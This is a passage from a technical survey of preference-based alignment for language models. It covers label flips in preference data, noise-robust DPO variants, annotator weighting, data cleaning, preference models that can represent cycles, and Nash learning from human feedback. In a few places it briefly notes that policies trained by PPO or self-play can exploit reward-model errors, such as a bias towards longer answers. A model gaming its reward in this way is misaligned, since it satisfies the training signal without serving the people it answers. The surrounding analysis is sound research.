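| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | DPO | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
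| | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

With 40% of labels flipped, DPO loses 16 to 19 points. The reward models lose 10 points with Llama and 18 to 20 with Qwen, so neither approach is clearly more robust. The reward-model rows don't involve reinforcement learning. Instead, the original model wrote 20 answers and the reward model picked one, which limits how much the reward model's mistakes can affect the output. A model trained with PPO could exploit the same mistakes much further.

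Flips that follow a pattern are a different problem, because a model can learn the pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to flip using a formula based on features of the answers, such as their length. They measured how often DPO's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly. For Pythia-1B trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 68.2% without flips to 58.6% at a 20% flip rate and 51.9% at 40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The run without flips used about 61,000 pairs and the others about 42,000, so flipping may not explain all of the first drop. On HH_Golden, where the preferred answers are much easier to tell from the rejected ones, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 58.6%.

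The quality of the generated answers followed a less regular pattern. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels left accuracy at 93.5% but cut the win rate against the original model from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell to 56% at 20% flips, then rose to 65% at 30%. A model can rank other models' answers well and still write poor ones, because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair.

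Flipping labels barely changes scores on some tests. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained Zephyr-7B on human preferences and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades out of 10. The model scored 6.75 before preference training. After DPO, it scored 6.72 with clean labels, 6.70 with half of them flipped and 6.58 with three quarters flipped. Neither correct nor mostly wrong labels changed the score much, so MT-Bench is probably measuring something that this training hardly affects.

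### PPO and DPO on the same labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) used both methods to train GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews, with the same flipped pairs for each. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was highest for positive reviews. The paper kept only pairs whose rewards differed clearly, so each had a right answer, and then flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average reward after training, including results for two corrections that the next part explains.

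| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | With label smoothing | With unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

DPO scored higher than PPO here, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so PPO's 0.78 falls within DPO's own range. The experiment used one small model on one easy task, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared the corrections within each method rather than PPO with DPO.

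Comparisons without added flips are also inconclusive. In 2024, separate studies by Hamish Ivison and colleagues and by Shusheng Xu and colleagues mostly found that PPO did better than DPO. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 30 matched pairs of runs, using three Chinese preference datasets and starting from two fine-tuned versions of each of five language models. PPO had the higher overall score on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, in 12 pairs when GPT-4o was the judge, and in 14 pairs, with one tie, when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

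People labelled only one of the three datasets. On that dataset, PPO won four of ten pairings when GPT-4o was the judge, and won seven and tied one when DeepSeek-V3 was. The result depended on the choice of judge more than it should in a comparison of training methods. Jin and colleagues set out to compare datasets and didn't measure how much disagreement each one contained.

### Losses that allow for a flip rate

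If developers know roughly how many labels are wrong, they can change the loss to account for the errors. Let $g$ now be the gap in favour of the answer labelled as preferred, and let $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. The corrections below also work for reward models, with the reward model's scores in place of the implicit rewards.

The simplest correction is label smoothing. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO:

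$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-g).$$

Label smoothing treats each label as a split vote. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a label for A counts as a 9-to-1 vote for A, and the reward gap that minimises the loss is 2.2 instead of infinity.

Smoothing keeps the gap from growing without limit, but it doesn't undo the flips. It further shrinks a gap that the flips have already shrunk. If everyone prefers A but 40% of the labels are wrong, the data split 60–40 in favour of A, and ordinary DPO would reach a gap of 0.41. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, cDPO's target share for A is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$, which lowers the best gap to 0.08.

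Several experiments found no benefit from cDPO. In tests by Devanathan and colleagues, cDPO scored below DPO at every flip rate from 5% to 75%, falling from 6.72 to 5.38 on human preferences. Tuning $\beta$ at a 5% flip rate helped both methods but left DPO ahead. cDPO's steep fall is more informative than DPO's flat scores on the same benchmark, because it shows that the benchmark can detect serious damage. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cDPO's average win rate was 0.7 points below DPO's with Llama-3.2-3B and 2.3 points below with Qwen-3-1.7B.

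Label smoothing has sometimes helped. It improved PPO's result on film reviews, and Xu and colleagues found that cDPO won 49% of comparisons on HH_Golden with 40% of labels flipped, against 27% for DPO. Limiting the gap may sometimes help more than the extra shrinkage hurts.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss that cancels the flips on average, robust DPO or rDPO:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

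The only changes from cDPO are a minus sign and a rescaling. To see why it works, take a pair whose correct label gives a gap $g$. The model sees that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite one with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average, the terms in $\ell(-g)$ cancel, and the terms in $\ell(g)$ add up to

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(g) = \ell(g),$$

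which is the loss on clean data. The price is more variance. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

Another approach is to model how the flips enter the data. If $\sigma(g)$ is the probability of the label without errors, then the probability of seeing it with errors is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\sigma(-g)$. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, maximises this probability and allows a different flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each example:

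$$\ell_{\text{FA}}(g) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-g)\big].$$

With one flip rate for the whole dataset, this loss differs only by a constant from UDPO, the loss in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected the same formula because its average differs from the clean loss. But Xu and colleagues prove that its minimum is in the right place if the flip rates are correct.

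The losses differ most in how they treat labels to which the model assigns a low probability. The table shows the weight of one label in a training step at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ when the labelled winner's implicit reward is lower than, equal to or higher than the loser's.

| Loss | Behind by 2 | Level | Ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
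| FA-DPO or UDPO | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that most contradict the model, and once the model has learned something, many of those labels are errors. FA-DPO and UDPO give them little weight. rDPO gives them even more weight than DPO does and relies on correct labels elsewhere in the data to outweigh them. Its weights also never fall to zero, so if a pair has only one label, training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, however large it already is.

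In the experiments with random flips, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate, averaged over both tasks and all three flip rates, was 71.4% with DPO, 85.9% with UDPO and 84.7% with rDPO. The reward model's average rose from 75.5% to 79.4% with the equivalent of UDPO, but only to 75.7% with the equivalent of rDPO. DPO gained more from correction than the reward model did, though best-of-20 selection leaves less room for improvement. UDPO also beat DPO by 14 points on summaries when no flips were added. Errors already in the dataset could explain that gap, but so could a general tendency of UDPO to memorise difficult pairs less.

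rDPO, which assumes the same flip rate for every pair, had more trouble when the flips followed a pattern. On UltraFeedback at a 40% flip rate, it ranked 47.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 70.8% for FA-DPO. FA-DPO estimates each pair's flip rate with a logistic regression on features such as the answers' lengths and probabilities, and alternates between updating the regression and the language model. If the estimated rate is above one half, the language model learns the opposite of the label.

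The result is impressive, but the test favoured FA-DPO. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model, which FA-DPO also uses, and gave FA-DPO some of the features that generated the flips. On UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO was about 5 points more accurate than DPO, but its win rate was the same.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Researchers can also find errors by comparing annotators when a dataset records who gave each label, because an annotator who is often careless will often disagree with the others. Huang and colleagues' reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO) builds on a statistical method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979.

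RGPO assumes that each pair has a true label: A, B or a tie. For each annotator, it estimates a table showing how often they give each answer for each true label. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses the guess to estimate the tables, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates converge. An annotator's reliability is their average rate of correct answers across the three labels. RGPO then drops every pair whose most likely true label is a tie.

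For the remaining pairs, it measures how far the annotators agree. Let $P$ be the share of votes for A, weighted by reliability and leaving out ties. The agreement score is

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$, where $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights vary.

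On MultiPref, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult queries, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.1 on Arena-Hard. Most of the Llama gain came from inferring the labels and dropping ties, since the model reached 37.5% and 45.4% without the agreement weights.

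One would expect this from the formula. With $\lambda = 1$ and equally reliable annotators, a 3-to-2 vote has a weight of 0.51 and a 5-to-0 vote has a weight of 0.88. The lower weight makes the model learn more slowly from the close vote, but the loss on that pair still keeps falling as the gap widens, with no minimum at any finite gap. Using the vote shares as targets would stop the gap for the 3-to-2 vote at 0.41.

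### Repairing the data

Developers can also correct the labels before training instead of changing the loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide. This stage was repeated eight times, and each round targeted pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, automatic checks kept a pair if its label agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-checked data and at least one other model.

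The quality of the human checking mattered a great deal. The reward model's average benchmark score was 71.0 at the start. Adding labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it to 71.4. Giving annotators guidelines specific to each pair, search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. Adding labels from language models without human examples raised it by only 0.1.

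The team also reversed labels from the discarded pairs and added the pairs back, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded pairs had mostly been even splits, reversing them should have added only noise, so many of the original labels were evidently wrong by the benchmarks' standard, which gives each pair one right answer.

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so RLTHF, a 2025 method from researchers at Microsoft, has people focus on the doubtful ones. A language model labels the whole dataset, a reward model is trained on those labels, and people correct the pairs where the reward model's scores suggest a mistake.

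Cycles are another possible sign of errors. ELSPR, also from 2025, cleans the data used to train judge models. It draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, finds groups of answers joined by cycles, and filters out the comparisons that cause them. Other methods delete the fewest arrows needed to make the graph acyclic, so that no path leads back to its starting point.

However, cycles reveal only some label errors. If the true order is A, B, C, flipping the label for A and B gives the consistent order B, A, C. If each of the three labels is independently wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, they form a cycle with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. At a 20% error rate, 16% of triples form a cycle but 49% contain at least one error, so about two thirds of the triples with errors are still consistent.

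Even when a cycle appears, it doesn't show which label is wrong. At the same error rate, four in five cycles contain one wrong label and two correct ones, and the rest contain two wrong labels and one correct one. Deleting one of the three labels at random removes a correct one 60% of the time. If each pair has many votes, margins can help, because the label with the narrowest margin is the most likely to be wrong.

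That reasoning fails when the cycle comes from groups with different tastes. In the earlier example with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the closest vote is the 55% majority for C over A. Deleting that result leaves the order A, B, C. This is a reasonable way to break a cycle, and some voting rules do something similar, but it overrules a real majority rather than correcting a mistake.

### When the minority isn't mistaken

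All these corrections assume that each pair has one true label, or at least one true probability that errors have distorted. If the disagreement is real, the same formulas reduce or remove it. Given enough labels and a flip rate $\varepsilon$, FA-DPO and UDPO fit the share $p = (q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, capped at 100%. The table applies this formula to votes that contain no errors.

| People who prefer A | Fitted share, assuming 20% flips | Fitted share, assuming 40% flips |
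|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58% | 75% |
| 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

Overestimating the flip rate is therefore dangerous when people disagree. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* recommends setting the rate high enough to cover any likely noise, but its proof that this is safe assumes that everyone would agree about every pair if there were no labelling errors. The paper estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are noisy. This is close to the share of pairs on which Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed, and they attributed most of that disagreement to taste.

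The correction can change which answer wins. In the earlier example about colours, an ordinary reward model scores red above blue, although blue is the majority's favourite. With an assumed flip rate of 40%, rDPO still puts red first, but UDPO's best fit puts blue first. UDPO's loss caps the predicted majority at 60%, so red's unanimous win over green counts for little more than a narrow win would. The two methods correct for the same supposed errors but favour different answers, so developers who choose between them are choosing a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

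When preferences form a cycle, UDPO can rank one answer first even though the data favour none of them. In the symmetrical cycle with two-thirds majorities, ordinary training gives all three answers the same score. With UDPO at an assumed flip rate of 40%, the three pairs' losses add up to 2.079 if the scores are equal but 2.073 if they are widely spaced in the order A, B, C. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B fit equally well, and each amounts to treating one majority as error. Equal scores remain a local minimum, so training may stay there. rDPO keeps the three scores equal.

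Flip rates that vary by example have the same problem. FA-DPO predicts labelling errors partly from differences in length, and length is the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. If most annotators prefer long answers, the regression may treat labels favouring short ones as mistakes.

Weighting annotators has a similar effect on people with unusual tastes. If someone agrees with the inferred true label only 30% of the time and never calls a tie, RGPO can treat their vote for A as evidence for B. Huang and colleagues say the inferred label is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but it is the only label the model learns from. RGPO also raises the share of MultiPref pairs that count as ties, and so drop out of training, from 12% to 29%. The dropped pairs probably include many on which people really differ.

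Experiments with flipped labels can't detect this kind of harm, because researchers treat the original labels as correct and measure how well a method recovers them. A method that always follows the majority therefore looks ideal. This is reasonable for questions of fact. If two annotators disagree about the boiling point of water, the model doesn't need to find a compromise between their answers, and a correction that makes it more confident is an improvement.

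Having annotators label some pairs twice would give a better estimate of the flip rate, which would limit the damage elsewhere. If an annotator has a fixed preference but errs at rate $\varepsilon$, their two labels for a pair will differ with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Annotators who contradict themselves 10% of the time would therefore have an error rate of about 5%, even if they disagree with one another far more often. Correcting for a 5% error rate would only change a 60–40 vote to 61–39.

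## Preference models that can represent cycles

A model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a cycle, even after wrong labels are corrected. To represent one, a model has to judge answers in pairs. A preference model takes two answers to a prompt and returns the probability that the first is preferred. A reward model combined with the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case, in which that probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

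### One network that reads both answers

The most direct design gives a language model the prompt and both answers as a single text. Developers can add an output layer that predicts the choice, or ask the model to reply "1" or "2" and use the probabilities of those two tokens. The network's predictions for A and B and for B and C do not constrain its prediction for A and C, so it can learn any set of win rates, including rates that form a cycle.

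Comparing answers in pairs takes more computation than scoring them separately. A reward model scores $K$ answers in $K$ passes, but a pairwise model needs a pass for each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 answers take 190 passes instead of 20. The order of the answers also affects the prediction, because a language model reads from left to right and processes the second answer in light of the first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that shuffling the order during training reduces this effect, but the predictions remain highly asymmetric. For example, a network might give A a 70% chance of being preferred when A comes first and 56% when it comes second. Developers can average the two predictions, but that doubles the number of passes.

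### Answers as points on a circle

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a design that needs less computation, the General Preference Model (GPM). Like a reward model, the network processes each answer separately, but it returns a short list of numbers (a vector) instead of one score. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors, so 20 answers again need only 20 passes through the network.

In the smallest version, answer $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

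$$s_{ij} = \lambda\,(a_i b_j - b_i a_j),$$

where the network computes the scale $\lambda$ from the prompt. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $s_{ij}$, a property called skew-symmetry. The two probabilities for a pair therefore always add up to 100%, and order effects disappear. If $b$ is 1 for every answer and $\lambda = 1$, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

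GPM normally gives every vector a length of 1, which places the answers on a circle. If $\theta_i$ is the angle of answer $i$, the formula becomes

$$s_{ij} = \lambda \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i),$$

so an answer beats every answer less than half a turn ahead of it. Put A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. B is 120° ahead of A, C is 120° ahead of B, and A is 120° ahead of C. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so with $\lambda = 1$ each answer beats the next 70% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.80$ the win rates are exactly two thirds.

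A single circle cannot represent every cycle, because it makes the three log-odds in a cycle proportional to the sides of a triangle, so each must be smaller than the other two combined. The earlier cycle among groups of 45%, 35% and 20% breaks this rule, since its log-odds are 0.62, 1.39 and 0.20, and 1.39 is larger than the other two combined. Larger versions of GPM give each answer several pairs of numbers, compare each pair with its own scale, and add up the results. Two pairs are enough for this cycle, because the second pair can hold part of each vector's length, which allows the vectors in the first pair to have different lengths.

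*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that vectors of $2K$ numbers, one vector per answer and with no restriction on magnitude, can reproduce any set of log-odds among $K$ answers. But the vectors in the proof are chosen by hand. A trained network has to compute them from the text, and the paper's models use only two to eight numbers per answer.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Suppose a fourth answer, D, clearly beats A, B and C, which form a cycle. One circle can't represent this. D beats only answers less than half a turn ahead of it, and the three answers in a cycle never fit within half a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use this case to motivate the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary score to GPM:

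$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the GPM comparison. If A, B and C score 0, D scores 2 and the cyclic part never exceeds 0.8, then D beats each of the others at least 77% of the time.

GPM can also represent this case with two pairs of numbers, one for the cycle and one for D's lead. Huang and colleagues argue that, however many numbers GPM uses, there is some cycle to which it cannot add a dominant answer. Their proof fixes the vectors of the answers in the cycle in advance and has every pair of numbers represent the same cycle. One pair could represent that cycle, which would free the rest for the dominant answer. The proof therefore shows that this arrangement of the vectors fails, but doesn't rule out one that works.

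The split into transitive and cyclic parts comes from game theory. For any set of log-odds, each answer's score is its average log-odds against all the answers, counting 0 against itself. The differences between scores are the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. In the cycle among the three unequal groups, the scores are 0.14 for A, 0.26 for B and −0.40 for C.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
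|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.74 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.53 | 0.74 |

(The last row appears not to add up because of rounding.) The uneven cycle is thus an even cycle plus a ranking that puts B first, as an ordinary reward model also does. Statisticians call this a combinatorial Hodge decomposition, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses it to extend the Bradley-Terry model in a similar way.

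The decomposition is unique because each answer's cyclic part must average to zero over its opponents. HRC meets this condition if its vectors average to zero, but its training does not enforce this. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average vector of about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single vector. They acknowledge that the "cyclic" part may therefore include some of the ranking, so its size does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

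GPM and HRC were tested on artificial data in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. HRC and GPM with four numbers per answer both learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the expected score for a model that gets the three pairs involving the fourth answer right and picks at random on the other three. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy. GPM with two numbers per answer never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

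### Cycles built from UltraFeedback

The artificial data follow a method from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. UltraFeedback rates each answer separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers looked for three answers to one prompt where, for example, A is rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for truthfulness, and C higher than A for helpfulness. They recorded these as preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A, without telling the model that the criterion had changed. They left out one criterion at a time, which gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each.

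Both kinds of model were built on Gemma-2B, a small language model, trained for 50 passes through the data, and tested on other pairs from the same dataset.

| Criteria, in order around the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
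| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A Bradley-Terry model produces a ranking, which can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. If the test pairs cover whole cycles evenly, its accuracy can't exceed 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results come close to that limit, though the paper describes the results as random guessing.

GPM's perfect accuracy shows that it can represent cycles when the data are full of them, but not that people's preferences contain such cycles. The ratings came from GPT-4, and each criterion taken alone ranks the answers consistently, so the cycles arise only from combining comparisons made on different criteria. A reward model that received the criterion along with the prompt could fit every label. The datasets also contain only triples that form cycles, always in the same order of criteria, whereas the model judges in the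 second section produced cycles in only a minority of cases.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also gives two examples meant to show that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. In one, three answers, A, B and C, describe an arts centre in Mississippi. The paper suggests that some people would prefer A to B for accuracy, some B to C for discussing the right institution, and others C to A for thoroughness. Each preference uses a different criterion and is attributed to different imagined readers. Adding up the four ratings for each answer gives C 17, A 14 and B 13, with no cycle.

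### Ordinary benchmarks

A more flexible model might still predict everyday preferences better. RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, test whether a model ranks an answer known to be better above worse ones. The first two rows below come from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and the rest from Huang and colleagues, who retrained all three kinds of model. For GPM and HRC, the table shows the best result across the vector sizes tried, which favours them slightly.

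| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, original | Gemma-2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, retrained | Gemma-2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

GPM's lead of 7.4 points on Gemma-2B shrank to 1.2 in the second set of runs, mostly because the Bradley-Terry model did better. HRC's lead of 1 to 2.5 points over Bradley-Terry is more consistent, but design details have effects of a similar size. Removing the limit on vector length raised one version of HRC on Llama from 70.7 to 71.3 and lowered another from 71.0 to 70.0. Huang and colleagues emphasise a set of 102 questions that each have several equally valid answers, but HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry there amounts to only one or two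 questions.

These benchmarks mark some answers as right and others as wrong, so their labels contain no cycles. Any improvement must come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the extra parameters or a scale that depends on the prompt. On Arena votes, which come from people with different tastes, a model that could represent cycles barely improved predictions.

### Policies trained on these models

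*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct by self-play, in which the model's own answers are compared with each other. With 8-billion-parameter preference models, the final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.6% for GPM and 40.9% for the Bradley-Terry model. But GPM also led to longer answers (2,385 tokens against 1,948), and its win rate after correction for length was lower (39.5% against 42.6%). The paper suggests that GPM favours answers that cover more aspects of a question, but the policy may equally have exploited a bias towards longer answers.

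Huang and colleagues ran the same self-play method with three types of preference model. When the preference models were built on Gemma-2B, the length-corrected win rates were 40.1% with Bradley-Terry, 40.3% with GPM and 43.0% with HRC. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 40.6%, 41.1% and 40.6%, so HRC no longer had an advantage.

Changing the weights of HRC's two parts over three rounds of training raised the results to 44.8% and 41.9%. The cyclic part had weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42, and the transitive part had weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58. A more extreme schedule on Llama made the cyclic weight negative in every round, so that training worked against the cyclic part, and the policy still reached 40.2%. The transitive weight also rose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cyclic part's effect, but it gives little reason to think that the cyclic part caused the gains.

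*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. With GPM as the reward in online reinforcement learning, the length-corrected win rate was 56.5%, against 41.9% with a Bradley-Terry reward. With only one pair of numbers per answer, it was 44.2%. One pair is enough to represent a cycle, so most of the gain must come from something else. The method rescales each pair separately to stop any single quality from dominating, and reduces the weight of any pair that starts to dominate. Leaving out either step lowered the win rate by about 4 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from making the reward harder to exploit, and none of the tests involved cycles.

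### Extra freedom can fit noise

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, giving up scores wastes data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare two ways to estimate win rates among $K$ answers with $n$ labels for every pair. They assume that true scores exist and, for simplicity, that the win rate is one half plus the score gap. The first method estimates how often answer A beats answer B from only the $n$ labels for that pair. The second estimates it from scores, so it also uses the comparisons of A and B with every other answer.

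With 95% confidence, the largest error of each is at most

$$\text{free: } \sqrt{\frac{\log(40M)}{2n}} \qquad\qquad \text{scores: } \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(40K)}{nK^2}},$$

where $M = K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. For ten answers and 100 labels per pair, the limits are 19 and 10 percentage points. For 100 answers they are 25 and 4. These are upper limits, but the typical error shows the same pattern: when the win rates are near one half, pooling reduces it by a factor of about $\sqrt{K/2}$.

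The free estimate treats each pair separately, which a trained network doesn't do. GPM uses the same vector for an answer in all its comparisons, and any network generalises between similar prompts. Both should narrow the gap, but we can't tell from the calculation by how much.

A preference model that can represent cycles can become overconfident when each pair has only one label. In the second section's example, 69% of people prefer A to C and the population's preferences form no cycle, but single labels often do. Suppose the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. A reward model trained on them gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts 50% for each pair. A free preference model can fit all three labels, so it predicts with near certainty that a person will prefer C to A, although only 31% do. The reward model avoids this overconfidence because no set of scores can fit all three labels.

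A mixture of several consistent rankings is a more limited way to allow cycles. Chawla and colleagues fit such a mixture and model noise explicitly by treating each choice as a coin flip with some probability. Otherwise, the choice follows the Bradley-Terry model for one of the rankings. In their validation tests, the fit recovered the original rankings reliably when there were up to four, and less well when there were five. Because a mixture can't produce the strongest cycles, it is less prone to fitting a cycle to a few stray labels.

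## Reinforcement learning as a game between answers

A preference model returns a probability for each pair of answers, but it doesn't give each answer a score that reinforcement learning can maximise. One workaround is to train the model to beat a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. This works poorly when preferences form a cycle. If the opponent always gives answer A, the best reply is always C, which beats A but loses to B. Game-based methods instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

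### The Nash policy

For a given prompt, the win rate of one policy against another is the average over the answers they write:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Imagine two players who each choose a policy. Each policy writes an answer, and a randomly chosen person picks the winner. Identical answers count as half a win each. The goal is to find

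$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. No policy can guarantee more than one half, because an opponent could copy it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy always guarantees exactly one half. This is the Nash policy, so called because two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by switching. Other authors call it a minimax winner, a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery.

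In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, let the policy give A, B and C the probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins

$$\frac{a}{2} + \frac{b}{3} + \frac{2c}{3} = \frac12 + \frac{c-b}{6}$$

of the time, so $c$ must be at least $b$. Opponents that always answer B or C require $a \geq c$ and $b \geq a$. All three conditions hold only if each answer has a probability of one third. Every other opponent is a mixture of these three, so none of them can do better.

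In an uneven cycle, the Nash policy gives each answer a share proportional to the winning margin between the other two. With the earlier groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 60 and C beats A by 10. The policy therefore gives A 60%, B 10% and C 30%, whereas an ordinary reward model ranks B first.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always gives that answer. A policy that sometimes gave another answer would lose more than half the time to one that never did. In the earlier example about colours, the Nash policy always answers "blue", whether or not green is an option, while the reward model favours red. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so with only two answers, a 51% majority gives the same result as a unanimous vote. At exactly 50%, every mixture of the two answers is a Nash policy.

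Random label errors don't change the Nash policy if there are enough labels. Flipping a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies every margin by $1-2\varepsilon$, and the Nash policy depends only on the signs and relative sizes of the margins.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, brought this goal to language models. They train a preference model that reads both answers, then use reinforcement learning to look for its Nash policy. They add a KL penalty for each player:

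$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the formula for RLHF's best policy, with the reward replaced by the answer's win rate against the policy itself. In the two-thirds cycle, suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 80%, B 10% and C 10%. RLHF and DPO leave those probabilities unchanged if every pair is equally common. The penalised game changes them to 63%, 7% and 30% at $\beta = 0.1$, and to 34%, 29% and 37% at $\beta = 0.01$.

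The same $\beta$ has different effects in the two methods, because the game uses win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, while RLHF uses scores, which can have any size. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 vote multiplies the odds between two answers by 58 in RLHF but by only 2.7 in the game, where even a unanimous vote multiplies them by 148. Munos and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each method and chose 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the game.

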